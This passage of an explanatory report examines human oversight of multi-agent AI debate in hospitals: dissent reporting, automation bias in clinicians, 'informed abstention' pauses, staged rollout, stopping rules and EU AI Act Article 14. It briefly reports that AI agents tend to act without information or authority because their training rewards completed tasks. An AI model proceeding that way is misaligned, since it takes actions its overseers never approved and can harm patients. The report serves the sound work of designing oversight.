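Dissent that remains after the debate is also worth reporting. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three models from different developers on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the models still split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone model was right in 25.5% of those splits. That is often enough to justify showing the minority view, but adopting it automatically would usually give the wrong answer. Shu notes that when a language model read the debates and decided which majorities to overturn, only 42.7% of its reversals were right and overall accuracy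 fell by 1.37 points.

A classifier trained on the behaviour recorded in the debates did better, and 81.2% of its reversals were right. He and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make the result look better than it is. In a hospital, such a classifier could put the most likely errors at the top of the reviewer's list without changing any answers itself.

The report to the reviewer should contain each agent's first answer and reasons, any later changes to those answers, the strongest unanswered objection and any information the agents lacked. The reviewer should also be able to read the original messages, because a model that summarises the debate may leave out the most important objection.

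### What a reviewer adds, and how review fails

A clinician can examine the patient, call a relative or order a test to get evidence that no agent had. A clinician may also notice a mistake that all the agents share. These advantages disappear if the clinician only checks that the panel's argument reads well.

Experiments with single AI systems give reason to worry that human overseers will follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group, which rated about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, rated only about 46% correctly when it was wrong.

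Explanations may not stop people from being misled by a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

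Both experiments showed clinicians one AI opinion at a time. Neither tested a unanimous panel, which might be harder to resist, or a panel with a visible dissenter, so it remains unclear whether showing dissent helps reviewers. A hospital could test this on past cases, including some with wrong recommendations, by showing some reviewers only the final recommendation and others the models' first answers as well. It should count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the right ones they reject, because dissent could make reviewers distrust the recommendations in general.

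Human review can also get worse over time. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills and attention people need when it fails. A clinician who approves hundreds of correct recommendations gets little practice at finding a wrong one. The department can have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the panel's, at least for a sample of patients. This would keep reviewers in practice and show how often the panel changes their minds, but it takes longer and is untested with debate systems.

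### Pause when something is missing

A group of agents can agree on an action that it has no basis for taking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that AI agents tend to proceed anyway because their training and evaluation reward completed tasks. They note that some tests give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

They propose "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next action, identifies what is missing and leads to a specific next step. Three conditions trigger it:

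- **Missing information.** An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" does not know which Sarah, how much or why, so it should ask for those details.
- **An unconfirmed fact.** If an agent cannot tell whether an earlier action worked, it should make one limited check and hand the case to a person if the check fails.
- **Missing authority.** Before a binding commitment or a change with serious effects, the agent should state the consequences and request explicit approval.

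The system pauses when a required condition is unmet, and it records the condition, the response and the outcome. Unlike the escalation rules in the previous section, these conditions do not depend on how confident the agents are. If three agents vote to discharge a patient, for example, their votes cannot replace a missing blood test or a doctor's signature.

In a preliminary test of tool-using agents, with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced the conditions blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions. It scored 75 to 92% for usability in scenarios where the action was authorised. About one hazardous action in ten still got through, so enforcement cannot replace limits on the agents' permissions. The test did not cover debates.

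### Introduce the system in stages

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are each safe on their own can still form an unsafe system. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, using simulations, data from real use, comparisons with suitable baselines and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. They leave each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable.

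After the test on past patients, the system runs alongside normal care, with its recommendations hidden from the staff who make decisions. If ten patients a day need admission, a month-long trial will include about 300 of them. If the system misses none, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. This stage reveals problems with live records and missing data, but it cannot show how clinicians will respond to the advice.

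A few trained clinicians then see the recommendations for a limited group of patients and remain responsible for every decision. The department follows up patients who went home and compares outcomes with those of similar patients treated without the system. The department extends the system's use only if the results stay within limits set beforehand.

The incident log should cover near misses as well as harm. For each incident, it should record the model and prompt versions, the evidence available at the time, the first and final answers, the reviewer's decision and what happened to the patient. Without the first answers, nobody could tell whether the discussion caused the error or repeated one those answers already contained.

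The department also needs a stopping rule before it starts. Suppose it accepts a 1% rate of wrong advice among recommended discharges and checks them in batches of 200. It could suspend the system after six wrong discharges in a batch. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen in less than 2% of batches, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten batches would be about 15%. That is acceptable, since a suspension only returns the department to its usual practice. The department should also suspend the system after any death or serious injury linked to it, until someone has investigated.

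After any change of model, prompt or group, the system needs new tests on held-out cases, then another period of hidden running. In Liu and colleagues' study, replacing two different models with two copies of the same model lowered accuracy on MMLU from 86.3% to 82.8%. Small changes to a prompt's wording can also matter. Batra and colleagues found that the same message had more influence when the prompt said its author had a strong track record.

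### What EU law requires of oversight

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties mainly according to what a system is for and does not single out multi-agent debate. The uses it lists as high-risk include triaging emergency patients, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping courts interpret facts and law.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

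- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight by natural persons, so having agents criticise one another does not satisfy it. The article does not require a system to record the agents' first answers or show their disagreements, but both could help a reviewer interpret a unanimous recommendation. A clinician without time to read the file or authority to reject the advice could hardly provide effective oversight.

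An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
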